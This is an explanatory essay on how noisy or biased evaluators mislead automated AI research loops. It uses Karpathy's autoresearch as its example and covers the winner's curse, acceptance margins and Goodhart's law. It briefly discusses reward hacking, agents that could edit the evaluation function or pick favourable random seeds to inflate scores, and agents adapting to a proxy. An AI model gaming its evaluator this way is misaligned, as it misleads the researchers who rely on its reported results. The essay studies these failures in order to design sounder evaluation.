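# Weak and fuzzy evaluators in automated research: why research taste has no unit test

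## The research loop, its evaluator and the meaning of research taste

In automated research, AI systems carry out some or all of the steps of scientific work: thinking of an idea, testing it, judging the result and deciding what to try next. Most of these systems today are agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs over many steps without a person prompting each one. They work in a loop in which an evaluator (a program, a person or another model) scores each candidate idea or experiment, and the system keeps those that score well and builds on them. Because everything the loop accumulates has passed through the evaluator, an error in the evaluator affects all of it.

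Some research qualities have good evaluators. For example, a program can measure in minutes how well a language model predicts text. But no program can measure whether a question is worth a year of someone's work, so research groups rely on experts, who disagree, on models trained to imitate experts, or on proxies. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the quality one cares about, as citation counts are used for scientific importance. Research taste is the skill of judging well which questions are worth the work.

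### A loop with one number

A small public example is *autoresearch*, from March 2026. Andrej Karpathy (2026), a founding employee of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, set an agent to improve the training of a small language model overnight on a single graphics processor. The project has three main files. `prepare.py` contains the fixed constants, the data preparation and the code that measures the result, and nobody changes it. `train.py` contains the model, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters) and the training routine, and the agent may change anything in it. `program.md` contains plain English instructions that the human writes and revises.

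In each turn of the loop, the agent reads the instructions and the current training file and chooses a change, such as a deeper network or a different learning rate. It edits the file and starts a training run, which stops after exactly five minutes. The script then prints one number, the validation bits per byte. If the number is lower than the best so far, the agent keeps the edit and starts the next experiment from there. Otherwise, it restores the previous version and tries something else. The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

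Bits per byte measures how well the model predicts text that it did not see in training ("validation" text). A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one given those before it. For a text of B bytes,

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens).

A model that gives the real next token a high probability gets a low total. Dividing the total by bytes rather than tokens keeps the number comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. The fixed five minutes also help make results comparable, since a large model and a small one get the same time whatever the agent has changed. But, as Karpathy acknowledges, results from different machines can't be compared, because a faster processor fits more training into the same five minutes.

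The rules also protect the evaluator. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which uses autoresearch as one of its tasks, forbids the agent from changing the evaluation function, the data loader or the time budget. An agent that could edit the evaluation function could lower the number without improving the model. A run that crashes or runs out of memory counts as a failed experiment, unless the cause is an obvious bug that the agent can fix quickly.

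Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped, as Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*. Applied together to a larger model, the changes sped up its training by 11%. Some critics replied that this was AutoML, the automated tuning of machine-learning systems, which the large laboratories had practised for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker because they had no language model writing arbitrary code and learning from earlier experiments.

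In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared language models with classical optimizers on the autoresearch task. They gave nine search methods 24 hours of processor time each, repeated each search with three random seeds, and started them all from a score of about 0.991. An agent that rewrote the training code using Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time, reached 0.9770 on average. TPE, a standard statistical optimizer that has no knowledge of language models and adjusts only 14 numerical and categorical settings, reached 0.9768. That gap is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so the fair reading is a tie. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which Opus 4.6 revised some of a classical optimizer's proposals. TPE had some human help, since the researchers chose the range for each setting by hand.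 Still, it could match a capable language model without understanding the subject because it could use the score to identify quickly and reliably which settings worked.

### What makes a score usable

In programming, the ideal evaluator is a unit test, a short program that runs one piece of code on a known input and compares the output with the right answer. For example, a sorting function gets the list 3, 1, 2 and passes if it returns 1, 2, 3. The test takes milliseconds, costs almost nothing to run, returns the same result each time, and directly checks what the programmer wants the function to do.

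Validation bits per byte is a graded score rather than a pass or fail, but it is close to a unit test in every other respect. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, generalises from cases like these. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five properties: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check correlates tightly with real quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. Karpathy gave a shorter list in November 2025, which Willison (2025) reproduced. It says that an AI can practise a task if the environment is resettable, efficient and rewardable, so that one can start again, make many attempts and score each of them automatically.

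People can sometimes make work easier to check by preparing the check in advance. Reading someone else's code for errors is tedious, but with a good set of test cases, checking it is almost instant. Wei points out that programming-practice sites work this way. Not every task allows this, and Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence, though finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

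The same loop can run on any task with a suitable numerical score. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) applied such a loop to three tasks: a language model under a size limit, a language model under a time limit, and an image classifier that had to train faster without falling below a set accuracy. The loop improved the starting recipe in all three.

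Karpathy's condition for using the loop is broad. Kahn quotes him as including any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a more efficient proxy "such as training a smaller network". Whether gains on a proxy carry over to the goal has to be tested. Autoresearch itself uses a proxy, training a model of about 50 million parameters for five minutes in place of the large models that people want to use. The 11% gain on a bigger model is evidence that the proxy worked for those 20 changes taken together. It does not show that each change helped, and the loop would also accept a change that helps only small models.

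Two kinds of error can separate a score from the quality it is meant to track. If q is the true quality of a candidate and s its score, then

s = q + b + ε,

where ε is noise and b is bias. Noise varies at random from one evaluation to the next. Training a model involves random choices, such as the initial values of its parameters, so two runs of the same design can end on slightly different numbers. Averaging n independent evaluations shrinks the typical size of the noise by a factor of √n. Bias recurs in the same direction each time, and averaging leaves it where it was. A network that learns slowly but ends up better will score badly in a five-minute run however often one repeats the run.

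A bias that is equal for all candidates does not change their ranking, just as a thermometer that reads two degrees high can still be used to find the warmest room. Bias is harmful when it favours some candidates over others. Wei's fourth property, which he calls "low noise", covers both noise and bias, but the two need different remedies. Running more evaluations reduces noise, but if the score is biased, it only makes the wrong answer look more certain. A weak evaluator is one whose scores track true quality only loosely, because of noise, bias or both.

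### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Many research tasks have no score like this. The alignment researcher Jan Leike introduced terms for this difference in "Crisp and fuzzy tasks", a November 2024 post on *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.) *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the AI Security Institute, defines these terms.

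A crisp task is one where people can verify success and experts reliably agree on it, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear evaluation criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Bowkis and colleagues treat the two as ends of a spectrum. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge in practice. Hardly anyone can state exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise one at once. The troublesome cases are hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is also systematically flawed, and asking more people who share the same training will not remove this bias.

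One example from Bowkis and colleagues is steering a body of research, which means judging which directions deserve effort and whether together they cover enough ground. As evidence that people do this badly, they cite the luminiferous aether, a medium through which light waves were supposed to travel. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues think such correction works well where hypotheses are easy to test and less well in fields like psychology, where they are not.

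Some questions are slow to check, and others may have no check at all. The post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* objects to lumping all hard-to-verify tasks into one class, which it likens to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. The bison diet question has a definite answer that would take time and money to find, whereas the question of whether a paper frames a problem fruitfully may have no settled answer. Leike allows for both cases in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, where he considers tasks whose ground truth is "out there somewhere" but usually unavailable, so that one has to build proxies for it. He adds that such tasks might not have one correct answer.

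Crisp tasks also contain fuzzy decisions. In automated red teaming, an AI system searches another for harmful behaviour. The resulting transcripts and counts look objective, but somebody has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Bowkis and colleagues note that these decisions affect whether the experiment is valid.

### Research taste and the missing test

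Research taste is the ability to choose problems worth solving, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Choosing a problem means estimating its importance and the chance of progress before anyone has made any. Designing an experiment means finding one whose possible outcomes would distinguish between the explanations that are still plausible. If every hypothesis predicts the same result, running the experiment carefully won't make it informative. Interpretation means telling a real effect from an artefact and knowing how far a result extends beyond the setting that produced it.

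In Autoresearch, the agent decides which edit to try next, and the loop scores that decision within five minutes. In this narrow sense taste does have a test, and human taste did not do especially well on it. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, Karpathy had tuned his training set-up by hand for months, and in one night the agent found adjustments he had missed. He concluded that researchers trust their intuition too much where an objective metric exists. He did not expect the gains to carry over smoothly to areas without one, saying "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse."

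Karpathy made the larger decisions before the loop started. He chose to work on a small language model, measure it by bits per byte and stop each run at five minutes. No part of the loop scores those choices, and a metric cannot be used to justify the decision to adopt it. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to take over such decisions in time, including inventing whole paradigms and the metrics to go with them. Their example is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

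Four features of research make these larger decisions hard to test, and one is delay. Researchers may discover a flaw in an experiment within days, while a poor choice of problem can take years to show, and the benefit of a good one may turn up somewhere unexpected. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about age 11. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and noticed that for nth powers the process always ends in a constant row of n!. He got no nearer to a proof, so a test based on whether he had solved the problem would have given the project a score of zero. But when a teacher covered difference sequences some years later, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have.

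Research choices are also hard to evaluate because nobody sees the results of the projects that weren't carried out. Suppose a laboratory can run only one of two projects, A and B, and picks A. The quality of the decision is V(A) − V(B), the difference in value between the two projects, but the laboratory observes only V(A). A successful project can be a bad choice if the alternative would have been better, and a project that fails can still have been a good bet. In autoresearch the problem hardly arises, because trying the alternative takes only five more minutes. When projects take two years, a laboratory can seldom run both, and nobody can rerun the history of a whole field.

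Experts also disagree, partly in their forecasts and partly in what they want. An experiment might eventually settle whether a method will work, but not whether a general theory is worth more than a working application. Averaging experts' scores would treat the second kind of disagreement as noise around one true value.

The last difficulty is that the value of an idea depends on what other people already know. A sorting function that passed its unit test in 2010 still passes it today, but a research proposal from 2010 may now be worthless because somebody has done the work, or more attractive because a tool it needed now exists. Even a perfect list of good and bad proposals would go out of date, so an evaluator built on it would need to know the state of the field when it judges a proposal.

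### Proof and understanding in mathematics

Mathematics shows the contrast most clearly, because checking a proof is as exact as evaluation in research gets. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI system can write a proof so that a computer checks every step and either accepts or rejects it. This check does not measure whether the theorem was worth proving. For example, one could generate true statements about arithmetic without end, and Lean would accept the proof of each.

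This mattered little for most of the history of the subject, since people chose the problems, but AI made it urgent. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. *After Math*, by the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026), describes the debate that followed over credit and the future of the discipline. Three days after the announcement, Terence Tao published a declaration signed by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding.

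The declaration explains that famous problems used to serve as landmarks. Anyone who solved one had almost certainly found new ideas on the way, and other mathematicians then spent years explaining and simplifying those ideas until they reached a textbook. A solution was therefore good evidence of insight. It stops being good evidence once a machine can produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, and the medallists fear that mass production of "true/false" statements could harm the field. The check itself still works, since the proofs are correct, but a correct proof is now a weaker sign of the understanding that people took it to indicate.

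Another possible measure of understanding is the "motivated explanation", which shows how someone might have thought of an idea and why the theorem was the right one to pose. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes widely watched videos about mathematics, proposes giving academic credit for such explanations. He concedes that their validity is not binary: "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations." He suggests checking whether a reader can see where each new idea in the text came from. This check is usable, but a reader still has to apply it, and readers with different backgrounds will find different steps obvious.

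The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding has practical value, because people who lack crucial parts of it cannot work out what they need to know. They therefore cannot simply hand over the questions and collect the answers. If Cohn is right, a research programme that maximised solved problems and neglected understanding would gradually lose its ability to choose the next problem.

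Not all experts accept the medallists' account of the goal. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but predicts that the objections "will not age well" in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, with symbolic calculation and then with computer-assisted proofs, and that it may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, as it already does with some human work.

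Gowers, also a Fields medallist, disagrees with the letter about the goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, others mainly want understanding and use problems to reach it, and many fall somewhere between. He counts himself among those whose temperament might seem wrong by the letter's standard, and he thinks the variety has been good for mathematics. An evaluator built to score the worth of mathematical work would have to weight these aims, and mathematicians who agree on whether every proof is correct could still reject the weighting.

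## How random error in the score misleads the choice of ideas

Even if everyone agreed on what makes a research idea good, a search could still choose badly because its scores are noisy. In the model s = q + b + ε, setting the bias b to zero makes each candidate's score right on average. But the search keeps the candidate with the highest score, and that score is usually high partly because of luck. This tendency of the top-scoring candidate to be worse than its score is called the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note that the same effect is known in animal breeding, decision analysis and the online experiments companies use to test product changes.

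### The size of the winner's curse

Suppose a search scores N candidates once each. Their true qualities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σq. The noise is also normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σe, and it is independent of quality and of the noise in other scores. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(σq² + σe²). Let m(N) be the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 2.0 for 25 and 2.5 for 100. The winner's expected score is

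m(N) × √(σq² + σe²).

Only part of this is quality. When quality and noise are independent and normal, the best estimate of a candidate's quality is its score multiplied by h = σq² / (σq² + σe²), the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. Multiplying the winner's expected score by h gives

expected true quality of the winner = m(N) × σq² / √(σq² + σe²).

With σq = 1, σe = 2 and N = 100, the winner scores about 5.6. But h is only 1/5, so the winner is worth about 1.1, a fifth of its score. That is better than a random pick, which would be worth 0 on average, but less than half the value of the candidate a perfect evaluator would have picked, which is 2.5.

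The formula also shows why noise matters more as a project matures. If the candidates differ less, say σq = 0.1, and the noise stays the same, the winner's true quality falls from 1.1 to about 0.01. Gains do shrink in real projects. *Rehearse* (2026) analyses logs from the AutoSOTA project, where 70% of the changes that agents proposed in the first two iterations improved the metric, against 43% from the sixth iteration on. The average improvement from successful changes fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. A scoring procedure precise enough to choose among the first ten ideas may therefore be useless for choosing among ideas a hundred attempts in.

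### Fewer candidates, scored more often

Averaging several runs reduces the noise, but on a fixed budget it also means testing fewer ideas. The table applies the formula to a budget of 100 evaluations, again with σq = 1 and σe = 2.

| Candidates | Runs per candidate | Winner's average score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 25 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
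| 10 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 25 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Scoring 25 candidates four times each beats scoring 100 once, even though it leaves three quarters of the ideas untested. Scoring fewer candidates more times each loses more in variety than it gains in precision. When there is little noise, scoring all 100 once is better. If σe were 0.2, it would find a candidate worth 2.5, compared with 2.0 from scoring 25 four times. A laboratory therefore has to measure its noise before deciding how often to repeat a test, and the simplest way is to run one unchanged version several times.

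An agent that repeats an experiment to average out random error also has to repeat the step that produces the error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained the same model on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values of some parameters and the order of the data. The variance in scores across seeds was roughly twice the variance from testing on a limited sample of questions, which is what the usual error bars measure. Adding test questions doesn't reduce the variance from training, so each useful repeat requires a new training run, the step that takes the most compute. The seeds should be fixed in advance, since an agent free to choose them could keep only those that happened to score well.

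The number of repeats needed also depends on the metric. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tested metrics for sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Across five seeds, one metric varied by 16 to 39% of its value in the settings where its scores were close to zero, so comparing single runs there shows mostly noise. Another varied by only 3 to 6% but still needed averaging over several seeds. For four others, a single run was enough for almost any plausible comparison.

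When the score is a running time, the order of the tests also matters, because the computer may be busier or warmer during some tests than others. *BOXBOX* (2026) describes an agent that kept trusting single fast runs even after reviews had warned against it. The remedy was a standing instruction to keep an unchanged reference version, warm up both versions in the same way, alternate their runs and compare medians. All such averaging assumes that errors are independent, but the errors of several judges may not be.

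### Noise in a loop that keeps its winners

Luck can accumulate in a loop because the loop selects repeatedly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what happens if an agent makes 99 proposals that are all exactly as good as the starting version. The loop scores each version once and accepts any proposal that beats the best score so far. Among i equally good versions, the latest has a 1 in i chance of having the highest score, so the expected number of accepted proposals is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. The log would show about four improvements and a total gain of about 2.5 noise standard deviations, although the true gain would be zero.

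*Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), a paper on how to pay contributors to open research challenges, reports a similar test on a real model, a small language model scored, as in autoresearch, by validation bits per byte. When a change only renamed a variable, a check that compared one run of the new version with one fresh run of the old accepted it 8 times in 20. Autoresearch also tests each change with a single run, but it compares the result with a stored best score, which makes later false acceptances rarer.

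Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in loops that improve a prompt. A small model from the Qwen family performs a task under a written instruction. In each generation, it receives the current instruction and four of its own mistakes, and writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a selection set of n questions and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction. Like most such systems, the loop reuses the same questions in every generation, of which there are 20. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 held-out questions to estimate true quality. The three tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they call for (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages by intent (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

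They wrote down their hypotheses before the main runs and used eight seeds per setting. With 16 selection questions, the loop's final score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On TREC, the larger set also produced better instructions, raising the smaller model's true gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points. On GSM8K, it made no detectable difference.

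The reported gains were most misleading when there was little room for improvement. When Hu and Tang started a newer model from an already competent instruction, the average reported gains from loops with 16 questions were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by only −1.5 and +0.2 points.

One reason is that most proposals were harmful. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the setting. Suppose a change is truly worse than the incumbent by one noise standard deviation. A loop that keeps anything with a positive measured gain will accept it 16% of the time. When it does, the error averages 1.53 standard deviations, so the log records an average gain of about half a standard deviation for a harmful change.

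Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, an existing prompt optimizer, on a fixed budget, so scoring each program on more questions left fewer evaluations for finding new programs, as in the table above. After 2,250 evaluations on TREC, GEPA had collected 91 candidate programs when it used 16 validation questions, and 9 when it used 256. The true gain was 18.5 points with 16 questions and 19.0 with 256, but the gains estimated from the validation scores were 45.0 and 17.0. With 16 questions, the wider search made up for the noise in choosing a program, but the validation score still overstated how much the program had improved.

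### How a lucky score locks in a bad version

In the worked example, the winner has a recorded score of 5.6 but a true quality of 1.1. A new candidate with a true quality of 2.5 will replace it only if the candidate's own score is too high by more than 3.1, which happens about 6% of the time. The loop will therefore usually reject a candidate that is more than twice as good. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. The error in the winner's score counts against every later candidate unless that candidate's score happens to include the same error.

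Their evidence for lock-in is suggestive. In runs where they scored every candidate on the held-out questions, the share that appeared to beat the incumbent fell from 61% in the first generation to 1.7% in generations 11 to 20, while the share that beat it on the held-out questions fell only from 50% to 16%. But nearly all of those late held-out improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, about the standard error of the held-out measurement, so many may not have been real.

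One possible remedy is to score both versions on new questions in each generation, but the true gain was smaller when Hu and Tang tried this in one setting with three seeds. The loops with new questions accepted 33 changes instead of 16 and ended with a true gain of 14.4 points instead of 21.3. A likely explanation is that an inflated score makes the incumbent hard to replace, which blocks bad changes as well as good ones and so helps when most proposals are harmful. Three seeds are too few to settle the matter, and the loops with new questions also had fewer valid candidates to choose from.

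### Requiring a margin

A more deliberate protection is to require a candidate to beat the incumbent by a minimum margin. The table gives the chance that a candidate with a given true gain is accepted. Both the gain and the margin are in standard deviations of the noise in the measured difference between the two versions.

| Margin | No true gain | True gain of 1 | True gain of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
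| 0 | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| 2 | 2% | 16% | 50% |

Raising the margin from 0 to 2 removes nearly all the useless changes, but it also rejects 84% of the changes with a true gain of 1 and half of those with a gain of 2. The only way to reject fewer good changes without accepting more useless ones is to reduce the noise, which requires more runs.

In *AutoScientists*, a team of agents builds on one shared best version, the champion. One false promotion corrupts every later comparison, a danger Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) call "champion pollution". To guard against this, the system accepts a candidate after a single run only if it beats the champion by more than two standard deviations of the noise. If the gain is positive but smaller, the system runs the candidate again with a second seed and requires both runs to beat the champion. It estimates the noise from these pairs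 of runs, so it needs no separate calibration.

Even with the second run, a change that does nothing passes a third of the time if the champion's recorded score comes from one ordinary run. It passes whenever the champion's run scores worst of the three, and each run is equally likely to score worst. Running the champion again as well would help, because its recorded score is used in both comparisons.

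Using a fixed margin also assumes that all candidates are equally noisy. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.011 to 0.112 bits per byte, depending on the training recipe. If the margin is set for a stable recipe, many lucky runs of a noisy one will exceed it.

How large should the margin be? Hu and Tang derive an answer for a single decision with independent noise. If proposals have an average true effect μ and a spread σq around it, the loop should accept a candidate when its measured gain exceeds

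−μ × σe² / σq²,

where σe is now the noise in the measured gain. If the average proposal is neutral, the best margin is zero. If it is harmful by 0.5, with σq = 1 and σe = 2, the best margin is 2. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how good the agent's ideas usually are, and a loop has to learn this from a pilot in which it measures many proposals accurately.

Such calibrated rules worked in isolated decisions. With 16 fresh questions, a greedy loop, which accepts any measured gain, lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision. A rule calibrated on a pilot did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted changes in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. This advantage disappeared over complete runs, where the calibrated rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance. A rule that confirmed each winner on a second half of the questions ended 1.6 points below.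 Neither difference was statistically clear. A standard significance test did worse on TREC, where it gave up 7.4 points of true gain with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger. On Banking77, where there was little to gain, the test rejected every change without any loss.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, found a similar trade-off in a different task. Their agent improved a program that classifies land by forest cover, with up to eight proposals in each of 200 rounds. Greedy acceptance on 2,000 test examples produced 75 false promotions over 30 runs, nearly a fifth of the changes it accepted. A Bonferroni rule, which divides a 5% allowance for error evenly among the 1,600 possible comparisons, produced none. But it accepted only 1.3 changes per run and improved accuracy by 2.35 points, against 7.04 for greedy acceptance. With 10,000 examples,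 the Bonferroni rule improved accuracy almost as much as greedy acceptance did, by 6.90 points against 7.19.

Their own method, REUSE, made no false promotions in either case and gained 7.02 points with the smaller set. It gives a larger share of the error allowance to early rounds. It also tells the agent only which proposal, if any, it accepted, and this limits how far later proposals can adapt to the test examples. Its final program was no better than the greedy one, so greedy acceptance would have been enough here for someone who only wanted a better classifier. But a fifth of the greedy results were wrong, which matters to someone who wants to know which changes work.

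An acceptance rule also needs a stopping condition. *Regimes* (2026) describes a run in which a loop accepted five changes in a row. Its held-out gain reached 0.09, but the last two changes, which were no better than coin flips, brought it back down to 0.01. The proposed fix is to stop once successive gains no longer exceed the noise.

### Testing the winner again

The runs used to pick a winner give a biased estimate of its quality. *Who Moved the Frontier?* simulated a series of submissions and added up the gains of the accepted ones. The gains measured in the runs that decided acceptance totaled 6,974 thousandths of a bit per byte, while the true total was 3,194. Measuring each accepted change again on fresh runs removes this bias but requires extra runs for every accepted change.

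A system can also test a change on fresh data before accepting it. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proposes a loop in which the agent may write its own tests for debugging, but a separate program compares the candidate with the current version on hidden cases before any change goes into use. Saving the held-out test for the end takes less testing. The AI developer Anthropic did this when its agents searched for ways to reduce ten alignment failures. It tested the best method from the search on a held-out benchmark.

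In Hu and Tang's loops, a final check compared the starting and current instructions on 64 unused questions. Its 128 evaluations were a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection questions uses to choose candidates. The check removed the reported gain's average overstatement of 10.8 points and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the average true gain was only 6.2 points, so one such check could not reliably distinguish a typical improvement from none. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

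Another remedy is to shrink each score towards the mean, which needs no new evaluations. In the worked example, multiplying the winner's 5.6 by h = 1/5 gives 1.1. If all candidates have had the same number of runs, shrinking corrects the estimates without changing the ranking. If the number of runs differs, it can change the winner. Suppose one candidate scored 5 in a single run and another averaged 4 over four runs. The first shrinks to 1, but the second, whose average has half as much noise, shrinks to 2 and is the better choice. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 questions, shrinking reduced the average overstatement to 0.7 points, but the error in particular settings still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Shrinking is only as good as the estimate of h, and it doesn't account for the luck that builds up when a loop reuses the same questions.

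A held-out test also loses its value if researchers use it to choose among several finalists, because the highest result is then partly luck again. Such lapses are common. Hu and Tang cite a 2026 audit by L. Arce of 41 papers on self-improving agents, which concluded that most fall into two or more evaluation traps. Chen and colleagues examined a larger set, including 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% tested the result on tasks not used for selection, 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and tested each outcome, and 19% used an acceptance rule that allowed for noise. An AI system assigned most of these labels, and in the sample that people checked, only 45% of studies had tested the result on tasks not used for selection.

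### Cheap screening before costly tests

A search can also work in stages, so that it doesn't have to choose between testing many candidates and scoring them precisely. Suppose the budget is again 100 evaluations, with σq = 1 and σe = 2. The search scores 50 candidates once, scores the top five ten more times each, and then picks the one with the best average over all eleven scores. The winner's expected true quality is about 1.6, compared with 1.4 for the best single-stage plan in the table. The staged plan does better because it doesn't repeat evaluations of candidates that already look poor.

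GEPA applies the idea by trying each new proposal on a handful of examples before running a full validation pass. Screening can even come before the first run, as in AutoScientists, where agents criticise one another's proposals. *Rehearse* argues for judging proposals in advance on the ground that, late in a search, most experiments end with the agent undoing the change. On two further tasks, its loop finished ahead of an ordinary one in 9 of 10 runs.

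Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest to train the best language model under tight limits on size and computation, is a larger-scale example. AI Engineer's *How Autoresearch Is Changing ML Research* (2026) reports a talk by Zhengyao Jiang, whose company Weco entered an agent called Aiden. The agent ran about 1,300 experiments in 22 days and submitted only results that passed an internal quality check. Its submissions reached the leaderboard 28% of the time, while the contest as a whole accepted 47 records from about 2,000 submissions. Jiang did not explain in the talk how the check worked, so it is unclear how much of Aiden's success came from screening.

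Screening discards some good ideas. In the two-stage example, a single noisy score selects five of the 50 candidates to keep. The truly best candidate is not among them roughly six times in ten, and the later tests cannot recover it, however precise they are.

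## How a search exploits what the metric leaves out

Repeating an evaluation does not help when every repeat errs in the same direction. Suppose the search with 100 candidates and σq = 1 has no noise, but its score contains a bias that varies between candidates with a standard deviation of 2, independently of their quality. Selection works as it does with noise, so the winner again scores about 5.6 and has a true quality of about 1.1. On a second run, a winner that had benefited from noise would score about 1.1, but the biased winner scores about 5.6 every time.

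If the score contains both kinds of error and the search runs each candidate n times, the winner's expected true quality is

m(N) × σq² / √(σq² + σb² + σe²/n),

where σb is the standard deviation of the bias. With σb = σe = 2, this rises from about 0.8 with one run per candidate to 1.1 with an unlimited number. No amount of repetition brings it closer to the 2.5 that a perfect evaluator would find.

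Bias also builds up in a loop more reliably than luck does, because an edit that exploits a bias stays in the code for every later version, while luck affects only a single run. In autoresearch, an edit that speeds up early learning but worsens the final result would raise the five-minute score in each later experiment, and the agent could then add more edits of the same kind. Raising a score in a way that does not achieve the intended goal is called reward hacking, and it can happen without any intent to cheat.

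### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government relies on them for control. Goodhart's law now means, more broadly, that a proxy becomes a worse guide to quality once someone optimises it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

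In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, selecting for a high proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. The winner's curse is one example, and another is a laboratory that picks the best of 100 training recipes by their five-minute results. Part of the winner's lead will come from features that help only in short runs, so the recipe tends to do less well in long runs than its score suggested, though it still beats a random pick on average.

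In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range of candidates but stops tracking it at the extremes, where nobody has checked. The candidate with the best proxy score can then be worse than one picked at random. For example, raising the learning rate might improve both short and long training runs within the usual range, but beyond it, the recipe that leads after five minutes may become unstable after an hour. A stronger search reaches such cases more often, so it can return a worse recipe than a weaker search would.

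The causal form arises when the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Careful researchers tend to run many ablations (experiments that remove one component of a method at a time), so papers with many ablations may well have sounder conclusions. If a laboratory then tells its agents to include ten ablations in every paper, they run more ablations but may be no more careful about anything else.

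In the adversarial form, another agent has its own reasons to score well and adapts to the proxy. A company that wants to top a public benchmark can train its model on questions that resemble the test. Similarly, an AI agent that receives a score after every attempt may raise its score in ways its designers did not consider.

The remedies differ too. Shrinking a score towards the mean corrects a regressional error if one knows the size of the bias. The remedy for an extremal error is to test the winner under the conditions in which people will use it. For a causal error, it is to run an experiment that changes the proxy and measures whether quality changes with it. If there is an adversary, it must not have access to the evaluator.

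### How far a proxy can go

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. They studied reward models, which are trained to predict which of several answers people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the small reward models. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

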